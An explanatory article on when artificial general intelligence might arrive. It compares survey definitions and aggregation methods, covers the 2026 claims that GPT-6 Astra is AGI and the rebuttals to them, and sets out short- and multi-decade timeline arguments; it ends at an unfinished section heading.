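# Will artificial general intelligence arrive within a human lifetime? What AI researchers and the public believe

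## What the question means: AGI, a lifetime, and a date in a survey

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work at least as well as people can. Most AI in earlier decades did only one job, such as playing chess. The language models behind today's chatbots do many jobs, some very well and some badly, and several of the companies that build them say AGI is their goal. Researchers, forecasters and the public disagree about when it will arrive. Some think it is already here, and others think nobody now alive will see it. They disagree partly about the facts and partly because they use the term to mean different things.

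The definition of AGI has been changing for almost thirty years. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, quotes a definition from 1997 that grew out of debates on international security: AI that rivals the human brain in complexity and speed and is usable wherever industry or the military would otherwise need human intelligence. In 2018 OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, wrote a more economic definition into its charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, replaced the single threshold with five levels, from "Emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person) to "Superhuman" (better than every skilled person). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation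 RAND, lists eight kinds of definition now in use. One of them depends on whether AI changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did, regardless of its skill.

### Four definitions side by side

The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that questioned authors at leading AI venues in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Their main question is about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the 2025 paper on the 2022 and 2023 rounds, give the wording: HLMI exists when unaided machines "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are to leave out work in which being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury. They are also to "Think feasibility, not adoption", so a machine that could do the work counts even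 if no employer wants it. (The label has an easier meaning too. Sarma and colleagues take theirs from a survey that the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013, where HLMI need only do most professions as well as a typical person.)

AI Impacts asks a separate group of respondents a second question, about "full automation of labor". An occupation becomes fully automatable when machines can do it better and more cheaply than people, and full automation of labor arrives when every occupation is fully automatable. The jury exemption and the feasibility instruction apply here too.

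Respondents put HLMI and full automation of labor decades apart, though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks and the two ought to arrive at about the same time. In the newest round, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, the researchers gave even odds of HLMI by 2042 and of full automation by 2098. Nobody knows why the gap is so wide. Grace and colleagues point out that only the HLMI question tells people to assume that science continues without major disruption. They also note that people reach the question on full automation after considering truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one by one, and then whichever job they expect to be automated last. In the 2024 preprint of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest that people may picture physical work when they hear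 "occupation" and desk work when they hear "task", or may confuse what machines could do with what employers will let them do. Sarma and colleagues make the second mistake in a report that language models largely drafted before people checked it. They describe full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment, which the survey's wording rules out.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly asks AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts) about the future of AI. For the spring 2026 round, the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines the target as a commercially available system that, in every primarily non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical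 tasks. The comparison is with how people performed in 2025, and running the system may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labor. A footnote to the same article instead describes the target as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, and doesn't mention cost. That is a harder standard of skill, and it is somewhat unclear which definition the panelists had in mind.

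Looser definitions require breadth and ordinary competence. The news outlet Cybernews polled 103 researchers and defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-educated person, including tasks it was not originally trained to do (Playtech, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 2026).

| Definition | Work it covers | Whom the system must match or beat | Cost | Must it be on sale? |
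|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Every task | "Human workers", at no stated level | Below human labor | No |
| Full automation of labor | Every occupation | "Human workers", at no stated level | Below human labor | No |
| LEAP's AGI | 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | A 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | Up to five times human labor | Yes |
| Cybernews's AGI | A wide range of intellectual tasks | A well-educated person | No limit | No |

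A hypothetical system shows how much these definitions differ. Suppose a company sells a program that drafts contracts, audits accounts, writes software and plans lessons better than nine in ten professionals did in 2025, and does as well in every other desk job. It has no body, and an audit that takes $100 of an accountant's time takes $300 of computing. This is AGI under LEAP's definition, because three times the human cost is within its limit, and it easily meets Cybernews's definition. On a plain reading it is not HLMI, because it cannot wire a house and costs more than the accountant. It is even further from full automation of labor, because electricians and surgeons would still be doing their jobs.

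If the program were cheap and had capable robots, but the company kept it in its laboratory for fear of misuse, HLMI would have arrived and LEAP's AGI would not, because nobody could buy it. So the definitions can't be ranked neatly from easy to hard, and a survey date for one can't simply be converted into a date for another.

Current AI systems can meet a loose definition of AGI and fail a strict one. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a paper on AI that does AI research, reports that the best systems complete research tasks that take human experts hours to days, but that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish. One such failure rules out HLMI. It doesn't necessarily rule out AGI under LEAP's definition, which allows failure on a tenth of the tasks in each job, and it matters little under a definition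 that asks for "a wide range". A researcher who told Cybernews that AGI already exists, as 22.3% did, can therefore agree about what current systems can do with a colleague who expects HLMI in the 2040s.

Because AI systems' skills are uneven, the date AGI arrives depends on how it is defined. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use AGI to mean a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They add that the first such system will be superhuman at many tasks, since current models already are. If a definition instead requires human-level performance on every task, AGI arrives only when the weakest skill reaches that level. Sarma and colleagues describe one attempt to score this unevenness, which divides general intelligence into ten domains and compares models with a well-educated adult, using tests borrowed from psychology.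 GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with long-term memory among the worst gaps. Matching a well-educated adult can therefore be a demanding standard if the definition requires all of that person's cognitive abilities and not just many of them.

People also become more capable as their tools improve, so the standard "better than a human" changes over time. Genewein and colleagues therefore compare AGI with today's individuals, and LEAP uses professionals as of 2025. The AI Impacts wording doesn't specify a year.

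A forecast also depends on which event counts as the arrival of AGI. Sarma and colleagues separate the first existence of a capability, probably inside the company that built it, from its wide use in products and workplaces, and both from the point at which it visibly affects productivity or jobs. When American factories electrified, the productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adopters. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so the old lag may be a poor guide. But a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right. Clearer definitions do not end the dispute, though. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different dates.

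### A date as a spread of chances

Someone who says "AGI by 2045" usually means a spread of probabilities over many years, which the field calls a timeline. A person might put the chance at 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. Here 2045 is the person's 50% year, the year by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. That year alone is a poor summary, because the same person sees a 10% chance that AGI arrives within four years of 2026 and a 10% chance that it still hasn't arrived by 2090.

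There are two common ways to combine many people's timelines into one. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the median, which is the middle answer when all the answers to a question are put in order. AI Impacts averages whole curves. In its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fit a smooth curve to each person's three points (a gamma distribution, a standard shape for waiting times), then average the curves year by year. The group's 50% year is where the average curve crosses 50%.

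These methods can give different answers from the same people. If three researchers have 50% years of 2035, 2045 and 2100, the median is 2045. But if their probabilities for 2045 are 60%, 50% and 10%, the average is 40%, so the average curve reaches 50% after 2045. Fitting gamma curves introduces another problem. A gamma curve always climbs to 100% eventually, so it can represent a respondent who thinks machines may never get there only as someone with a very late date.

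An average curve also hides how much people differ. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, an AI Impacts study of its 2023 data, recommends plotting the average with a band that contains the middle half of the individual curves. The narrow "confidence interval" on the published 2023 chart is easy to misread as agreement. Grace and colleagues say it is narrower than the year before because more people answered, not because respondents agreed more.

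Some survey dates are conditional. LEAP's median expert gives 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, but these figures assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. Without that assumption, the chance by 2050 is about 40% (80% of 50%), and it would reach 50% in the late 2050s. These estimates are rough, because the median answers to the two questions need not come from the same person. LEAP also counts AGI as having arrived when more than half the panelists agree that it exists, which could be later or earlier than its actual arrival.

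The form of the question matters about as much as the definition. In a fixed-year question, respondents estimate the chance of HLMI within a given number of years, such as ten, twenty or forty. In a fixed-probability question, they estimate how many years must pass before the chance is 10%, 50% or 90%. The two forms produce different answers, though the answers would match if people had a settled probability curve in mind. In 2023 Grace and colleagues randomly assigned half the respondents to each form. The fixed-probability half put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the fixed-year half put it 34 years away. Fixed-year questions also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate and weight the two equally, so the headline date of 2047 from the 2023 survey is a compromise between two quite different answers.

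### Whose lifetime

"In our lifetime" has at least three meanings, and people switch between them without noticing. It can mean the speaker's remaining years. If they live to 90, someone aged 60 in 2026 will die in 2056 and someone aged 30 will die in 2086. It can mean the life of a child born now, who would die in 2116 at the same age. It can also loosely mean "this century", the period LEAP uses, though almost nobody's life will end when the century does. A baby born in 2026 will be 73 as the century ends, with perhaps a couple of decades left, while today's forty-year-old would have to live to 114 to see it.

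A seventy-year-old scientist who says AGI won't arrive "in my lifetime" may be making a claim about the next fifteen or twenty years. A headline that changes this to "not in our lifetimes" extends the claim to ninety years. The claim is useful if the speaker predicts whether AGI will arrive before the death of someone alive today and gives that person's current age.

The person's expected lifespan then has to be compared with the whole timeline, because the 50% year alone can mislead. Someone who expects to die in 2056 and whose 50% year is 2058 has, by their own estimate, only slightly less than an even chance of living to see AGI. Calculating how the odds change with age requires actual survey curves.

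### What hangs on the date

A student choosing a long professional training is betting on what that work will pay from the 2030s on, and a 25-year-old paying into a pension is planning for the 2060s. Safety researchers who expect AGI in three years will work on existing models, while those who expect it in thirty have time to start from theory. Governments that rely on taxes on wages would need another source of revenue if machines took over most paid work, and tax systems change slowly. Plans to share AGI's wealth mostly assume that time is short. These choices depend on different events. Sarma and colleagues argue that safety measures should depend on what AI systems can do, because a dangerous system can do harm before it is widely used, whereas policymakers can wait for economic effects before changing policy on jobs and schooling and still have time to adjust. They cite war games from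 2024 in which participants' policy advice varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

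## The view that AGI is already here or a few years away

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a language model that can operate ordinary computer programs by itself. Greg Brockman, the company's president, closed the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI used to train the model, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". Many others in the industry don't go that far but expect AGI within a few years. Showing that AGI is already here requires a definition of AGI and evidence that a system meets it, while showing that it is close requires reasoning from present trends to systems that nobody has built yet.

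### "AGI has arrived"

Brockman offered his claim as a personal opinion. "For me personally, I do think we're there," he told reporters, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reported that he left readers to decide whether Astra qualified. In an interview recorded before the launch, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he was vaguer about which model qualified as AGI: "maybe it was the previous model, maybe it's Astra, maybe it's the next model". He thought AI would cross most people's threshold somewhere in that range. OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but he said it had not happened that way.

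His main evidence was computer use. Until recently, an AI system could usually work with a program only if a programmer had written software to connect the two, and many programs have no way to connect. A model that works from the screen with a mouse and keyboard can in principle use any program a person can. OpenAI showed Astra formatting a legal contract and building a 3D game while it searched for food and booked a tennis court. The company says Astra can also lay out a printed circuit board and draft a tax return from a wage statement.

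The interviewer asked whether real AGI would have to keep learning, since today's models mostly stop learning when their training ends and then rely on notes they write to themselves. Brockman regards that as an engineering detail. He cares whether the system behaves like something "that can learn from you, that can adapt to what your needs are". This is about as close as he came to a definition, and it doesn't specify how well the system must adapt or whom it must match.

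The claim still has a reasonable argument behind it. For decades AI lacked generality: a chess program could not read a contract. Astra drafts text, writes code, designs circuits and works on proofs, and it can handle some kinds of puzzles it has never seen. It makes mistakes and lacks some abilities, but so does every human, and we still consider humans generally intelligent. On this view, anyone who denies that Astra is AGI is really asking for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at nearly everything.

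The consultancy Forrester makes this complaint in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, using criteria it had published a year earlier, in August 2025. Forrester counts software as AGI if it pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating with people and machines, and building its own tools. It expects AGI to arrive in four stages. By its scoring, Astra is ahead of stage one on tools, because it wrote small software libraries to get through unfamiliar games. It only just passes on learning, because it loses what it has learned when a session ends. Collaboration is the weakest of the three. Forrester deserves credit for setting its criteria in advance, but its stage-one system need only be effective "within a specific domain under close supervision". That is an odd use of "general", and such a system would not count as AGI under any of the definitions compared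 earlier.

Huang offered much less. According to the Free Press Journal, he cited four years of progress in OpenAI's models, credited Nvidia's hardware, and added that another 400,000 of its processors were on the way. TechSpot (2026) noted that this was his second such announcement of the year. Fortune's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (2026) examined the first, in March, which, unlike the later one, came with a definition, though a narrow one about an AI that could build a billion-dollar company. Huang hedged that claim soon afterwards.

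Neither man applied the definition in OpenAI's charter, and press coverage of Astra gives other versions of it. Fortune (2026) says that OpenAI once used AGI to mean a system able to do all economically valuable work as well as people or better, while The Next Web gives the definition as "generally smarter than humans". OpenAI could try to determine whether Astra meets the charter's standard by gathering evidence for each occupation.

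### Astra against the published tests

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The paper found that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition, test or threshold, and that "no generally accepted empirical test" for AGI exists. It therefore compared Astra's results with the tests researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, which a machine passes if people cannot tell its conversation from a human's. The tests also include the coffee test, which a robot passes by making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and the employment test, which machines pass if they can do the jobs people do for pay.

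The AGI Society concluded that Astra's results are evidence on several of the dimensions researchers have proposed, but that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on others. For some of the oldest tests, including Turing's, the society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models. The scores it collected are also uneven. OpenAI reports 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 41.4% on AutomationBench and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the computer use that Brockman based his case on. Such percentages can't settle anything about AGI without human scores for comparison.

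The society also warned against crediting Astra with the work of other systems. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed proof of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger, unreleased model produced the proof and OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and check it, so the range of things the company's AI can do does not show that one system can do them all.

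ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI, though it had more reason than most to do so. Its ARC-AGI benchmarks are meant to measure the distance between current AI and AGI, which it defines as the ability "to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". The third version, ARC-AGI-3, puts a system into small abstract games without telling it the rules or the goal, so it has to explore, work out what is going on and plan. People can solve all of the games, but the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026, according to Chollet (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark. Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

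The difference comes from the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and sends back its moves. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes down, so every company's model is tested under the same conditions. The other harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories, using features OpenAI designed for Astra.

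With the second harness, Astra was efficient in its moves as well as accurate. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of actions that successful players took on each level. Astra took fewer on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before launching the benchmark, ARC Prize had thought that even an AI able to finish the games might need far more exploration than a person. It now acknowledges it was wrong. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, while the human testers earned roughly $13 for each game they tried.

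Even so, the organisation wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It had warned at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI, because the games are small and predictable and have fixed goals, unlike the real world. It also believes that a future AGI should solve the games with the standard harness, where Astra missed more than a third of the available score. Later results support its caution, because if a near-perfect score were enough, three companies would already have built AGI. By mid-November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

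### Gary Marcus's denial

The best-known denial came from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised the claims made for language models for years. He wrote *OpenAI's amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra* after OpenAI announced that the model had solved ten open mathematical conjectures, but before its release. He saw "no reason whatsoever to think Astra is AGI". He argued that people who thought otherwise were committing the fallacy of composition by inferring from success at one kind of thinking that success at every kind was near.

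Marcus also argued that success in mathematics in particular should generalise badly, because a computer can check a proof mechanically and generate as many correct practice problems as a company wants to train on. Programming largely shares these advantages, but military strategy does not, because nobody can check a strategy the way they check a proof or simulate the open-ended world it has to work in. As a precedent, he cited IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and then failed as a tool for treating cancer. His colleague Ernest Davis asked how many conjectures OpenAI had tried, since ten successes in ten attempts would mean something quite different from ten in ten thousand.

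According to Forrester, Marcus replied within hours of Huang's announcement that it contained "no evidence and no definitions", and called it an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". He responded more favorably to the model, Astra, once it was out. A forum post by gleem, in *On Progress Toward AGI*, quotes him as saying that it was by multiple reports a genuine advance, and that he felt vindicated because it builds explicit symbolic models of the games it plays, an approach he had long advocated.

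Davis's argument has held up fairly well so far. Most of the spectacular results since then are proofs, where he expected AI to do well, and the ARC-AGI-3 games also have fixed rules and outcomes that a computer can check. Some of his supporting doubts have held up less well. He wrote that translating human proofs into strict logical form did not seem close to being solved, but by 10 September OpenAI was reporting that Astra had done this for the Navier–Stokes proof, though outsiders had not yet scrutinized the work.

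A more general version of the objection is harder to test. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus responded to earlier claims by arguing that performance on individual tasks is not the same as intelligence. That may be right, but by itself it leaves open what evidence would be enough. Marcus set a clearer standard in a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. In 2024 they listed ten very different tasks and agreed that completing eight would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus said he would be surprised if Astra managed five. Forrester objects that several of the ten require something closer to superintelligence, and that Marcus had earlier helped write a less demanding definition, which scores models on ten cognitive domains.

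The same dispute broke out again in November, this time over superintelligence. Levent Alpöge, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Elon Musk then declared on X that undeniable superintelligence had arrived. According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), he named no model and presented no evidence. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, answered that cars still cannot drive themselves in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. His point counts against the claim that HLMI has arrived, but not against the claim that AGI, as LEAP defines it, has.

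### The dates company leaders give

Leaders who do not think AGI has arrived often expect it soon. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reported that in early 2025 the heads of AI companies were mostly saying AGI was two to five years away. They don't all mean the same thing by AGI.

| Who | What they expect | When | Date of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | AGI, undefined | Already here | September 2026 |
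| Greg Brockman, OpenAI | AGI, "blurry" | Here, or within a model or so | September 2026 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | A model at the level of a Nobel laureate in many fields | 2026 or 2027 | January 2026 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | A system with all human cognitive abilities | About even odds by the end of the decade | January 2026 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | AGI | By 2030 | Before September 2026 |
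| OpenAI's research leadership | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Target set in October 2025 |

Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has given the earliest dates. He prefers the phrase "powerful AI" and has compared it to a country of geniuses in a data center. Live Science's *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026* reported his view that it might come that year. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said his estimate of 2026 or 2027 would not be far off. On the same panel, Hassabis was more cautious and kept to about a 50% chance by the end of the decade. His standard is also stricter in one respect, since it requires every human cognitive ability, including those that earn no money.

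Altman's position on AGI has become less clear. He earlier predicted AGI by 2030, according to TechSpot. Days before Astra came out, he called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to a report cited in AInauten's *OpenAI hails 'new era of artificial general intelligence' with Astra model release*. At a conference on 1 December, he said that progress would speed up again in 2027 and that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) records no date for AGI in the speech. OpenAI's chief futurist, Joshua Achiam, had suggested in August that society might already have crossed the AGI threshold without noticing (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026, *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam*).

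OpenAI's research leaders set targets that outsiders can more easily check. In October 2025 Altman and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said they wanted an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that OpenAI said in September it had met the first goal. An automated AI researcher is central to the argument that AGI will come soon, though it is not itself AGI, since it need not be able to teach a class or run a shop.

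### Why a few years might be enough

The argument for this view starts from METR's measurements of how long a task, in skilled human working time, an AI system can complete. This time horizon has doubled every few months. A system that can complete tasks as long as a working day (8 hours) needs about eight more doublings to complete tasks as long as a working year (2,000 hours). That would take less than three years if the horizon doubles every four months, and almost five if it doubles every seven. Researchers have measured rates close to both, depending on the period. The past growth is observed, but extending it to year-long tasks is extrapolation, and METR considers its present tests unreliable for the longest tasks that current models can do.

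The next step in the argument is that AI takes over AI research. This is plausible because much of the work is programming and running experiments, which are easy to check and which models already do well. OpenAI's "intern" is evidence that this has begun, but OpenAI measured its own system, and people still choose what to study. Predicting a system that replaces researchers requires another extrapolation.

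Then progress is supposed to speed up. Suppose AGI needs six more years of research at the present pace. If AI makes all of that research three times as fast, it takes two years. But if half the work is waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips and AI speeds up only the other half, the total is four years, and even infinitely fast AI researchers could not get it below three. So the speedup depends heavily on how much of the research AI can accelerate, which nobody knows well.

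The last step in the argument, that the remaining gaps will close, is the most speculative. Its supporters reason that gaps that looked deep have closed quickly before. ARC-AGI-3 is the best example, since its makers expected human efficiency to remain out of reach. In another example, Brockman says that two years ago people at OpenAI would have said models needed to hold enormous amounts of text in working memory at once, but letting a model write notes on a scratchpad went "unreasonably far".

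Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, made a bolder case in November. In Raj (2026), *Superintelligence is arriving*, he recalls December 2024, when models began to solve the hardest problems in an American school mathematics competition. He argues that those problems demand more raw intelligence than most engineers or managers use in a working day, yet the models were still poor assistants because they lacked knowledge of particular fields and access to the right information. Two years of work on those shortcomings produced capable agents. Wang concludes that if AI can now help prove the Riemann hypothesis, what remains is "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". He also expects AI to conduct AI research on its own soon and to become "clearly superhuman" at improving itself, according to Anews' *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026).

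Wang's inference depends on a proof that mathematicians were still checking when he wrote. It also closely resembles the reasoning Marcus objects to, because it treats difficulty in mathematics as a measure of difficulty everywhere. The gaps Wang lists may not be small, either. Experiments in biology take as long as cells take to grow, and know-how in many trades has never been written down. Someone who accepts everything Wang describes could still expect closing those gaps to take decades.

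### How the AI Futures Project changed its dates

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has turned this argument into a model with explicit numbers, so revisions to the model show which assumptions matter. In April 2025 Kokotajlo, the forecaster Eli Lifland and several others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI fully automates programming early in 2027 and superintelligence follows by the end of that year. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but the years by which they saw a 50% chance were later. According to 80,000 Hours, the accompanying forecast gave roughly a 25% chance that superhuman coders would arrive in 2027.

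At the end of 2025 the group published a new model, which put full automation of coding several years later than the old one had. The main reason was that the group now expected less help from AI along the way. In the old model, it had assumed that AI would speed up research a great deal before it could do all the programming, and in the new one it assumed a much smaller speedup.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, moved the dates earlier again. Kokotajlo's 50% date for full automation of coding went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's, which had been later, moved by a similar amount. New models had done well on METR's tests, and the group now thought that the time horizon was doubling about every four months rather than every five or six.

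It is reasonable to revise a forecast as evidence comes in, and the group published its reasons each time. But modest changes to inputs that are hard to measure moved the dates by years, in both directions, within about twelve months. The group's own uncertainty is far wider than its headline dates suggest. In January 2026 Kokotajlo gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 90% chance by 2195. Lifland's corresponding dates were 2028 and 2165. Both therefore saw at least a 10% chance that superintelligence would not arrive in the lifetime of anyone now alive.

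### Do short dates just sell chips?

TechSpot wrote that Huang sounded as if he was trying to sell more Nvidia chips. The charge applies to other companies too. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that companies such as OpenAI revived the idea of AGI in the 2010s, first as shorthand for a machine that would rival human intelligence and then as a term "central to their marketing efforts". Investors will pay for expensive data centers more readily if they think AGI is close. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft also contained provisions about AGI, which the Stratechery interviewer believed had since been removed. According to the headline on Roytburg (2026), *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, the market didn't care about Huang's claim.

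A motive to exaggerate is a good reason to discount a claim made with little support, as Huang's was, but a weaker reason to reject an argument that outsiders can examine. 80,000 Hours accepts that company leaders want to raise money and that the job attracts optimists. But it says they also see the next generation of systems before anyone else and have been among the most accurate about recent progress, though too optimistic. It guesses that progress will be slower than they expect, perhaps by only a few years.

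People with no AI company to promote also give early dates for AGI. As of February 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, under a definition that includes some robotics. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with an excellent record, gave about a 28% chance by 2030 in 2023. But 33 superforecasters surveyed in 2022, before ChatGPT, gave a 25% chance by 2048. The forecasters who follow AI most closely tend to give the earliest dates. It is difficult to tell whether this is because they know more or because people who already expect AGI are more likely to follow AI. 80,000 Hours suspects some of both.

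The claim that AGI is near is hardest to dismiss as salesmanship when it comes from former employees of AI companies. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement even though he believed refusing would cost him his shares. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He gave no date, but the warning makes little sense if the danger is fifty years away. Both had money to lose by speaking, but their views are not independent of the companies' views, since many people join an AI laboratory because they already believe AGI is near.

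Some people who still work at AI companies have begun to say things that are hard to read as advertising. Pachocki wrote in September that no laboratory had solved the problems of controlling and monitoring AI well enough to keep scaling up "at maximum speed for much longer". Alex Bores, a New York legislator and critic of the industry, isn't persuaded by such statements. He points out that technology companies have long said one thing in public while their lobbyists do the opposite, and that OpenAI has worked to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states.

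## The view that AGI is one to several decades away

Many people who follow AI closely expect AGI some time between the mid-2030s and the 2070s. Someone aged 30 in 2026 has a good chance of living to see any date in that range. The median forecast among experts on the LEAP panel is 2050. In May 2026 the Indian newspaper Mint named three prominent researchers, Fei-Fei Li, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, among those who think AI still has a long way to go before it resembles human intelligence. According to 80,000 Hours, many sceptics now accept that AGI could arrive within 20 years.

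Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives 2040 as his median date for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), an interview with him and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. The two disagree less than their headline dates suggest. Within the next year, Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any video game sold on Steam, an online games shop, and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. He gives a 10–20% chance that, within three years, AI systems will start improving themselves so quickly that years of progress take months. Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50%.

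People who expect AGI in a few decades usually give some mix of three reasons: today's systems lack abilities that may take a long time to develop, the chips, power and money behind recent progress may run short, and people may slow the work down.

### Abilities that are still missing

Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI and later led Tesla's AI work, is most associated with the phrase "a decade away". In an October 2025 podcast, he said that agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, might need ten more years of work before they were really good. He thought many of the agents then on sale were "slop", according to *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

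He changed his mind about agents within months. In December 2025 he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. By March 2026 he had more or less stopped writing code by hand, and in May he joined the Anthropic team that does the first and largest stage of training. His latest statement is a post from October, a month after Astra came out. Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents* quotes him as saying that most professionals still see "only a modest uplift" while a small group feels "the vertigo of the curve going vertical". He guessed that about 5,000 people can use the strongest systems inside the laboratories, a rough figure meant to make a point. The post gives no date for AGI, so he has neither repeated nor withdrawn his October 2025 estimate of ten years, which points to 2035, at the early edge of this view.

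According to IlSoftware.it's *Karpathy avverte*, Karpathy now thinks AI helps most where a person can state the goal, give the system tools and check the result. These conditions hold for code but not for a great deal of other work.

The gap people mention most often is in learning on the job. After a year, a good employee knows which clients pay late and which of the boss's instructions to take literally, while a language model can only write itself notes about such things. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, listed this gap in an April interview, along with poor memory over long tasks and reasoning that still fails on simple points.

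Hassabis, though, expects AGI much sooner than the people in this group. In December 2025 he said it could be five to ten years away, and in October 2026 he said 2028 or 2029. He admitted that some of his urgent language is meant to get governments and economists to take the subject seriously. Someone who expects AGI in 2045 could agree with every item on his list of missing abilities and think each one will take longer to fix. The list therefore supports a late date only if there is some reason to think the gaps are hard to close, and several gaps that looked hard, including computer use, have narrowed quickly.

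Reliability may be the obstacle most likely to be slow to overcome. If a system gets each step of a job right 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the result, it will finish a 100-step job correctly 37% of the time and a 500-step job less than 1% of the time. Systems can catch many of their own errors, which is partly why they now manage much longer tasks than they did two years ago. But METR's headline time horizon is the length of task at which a system succeeds half the time, and that success rate is too low for work such as auditing. New models also don't always improve in everyday usefulness. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #197*, judged GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than the model before it but a step back in many practical ways, though that is one user's opinion.

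### LeCun's case against language models

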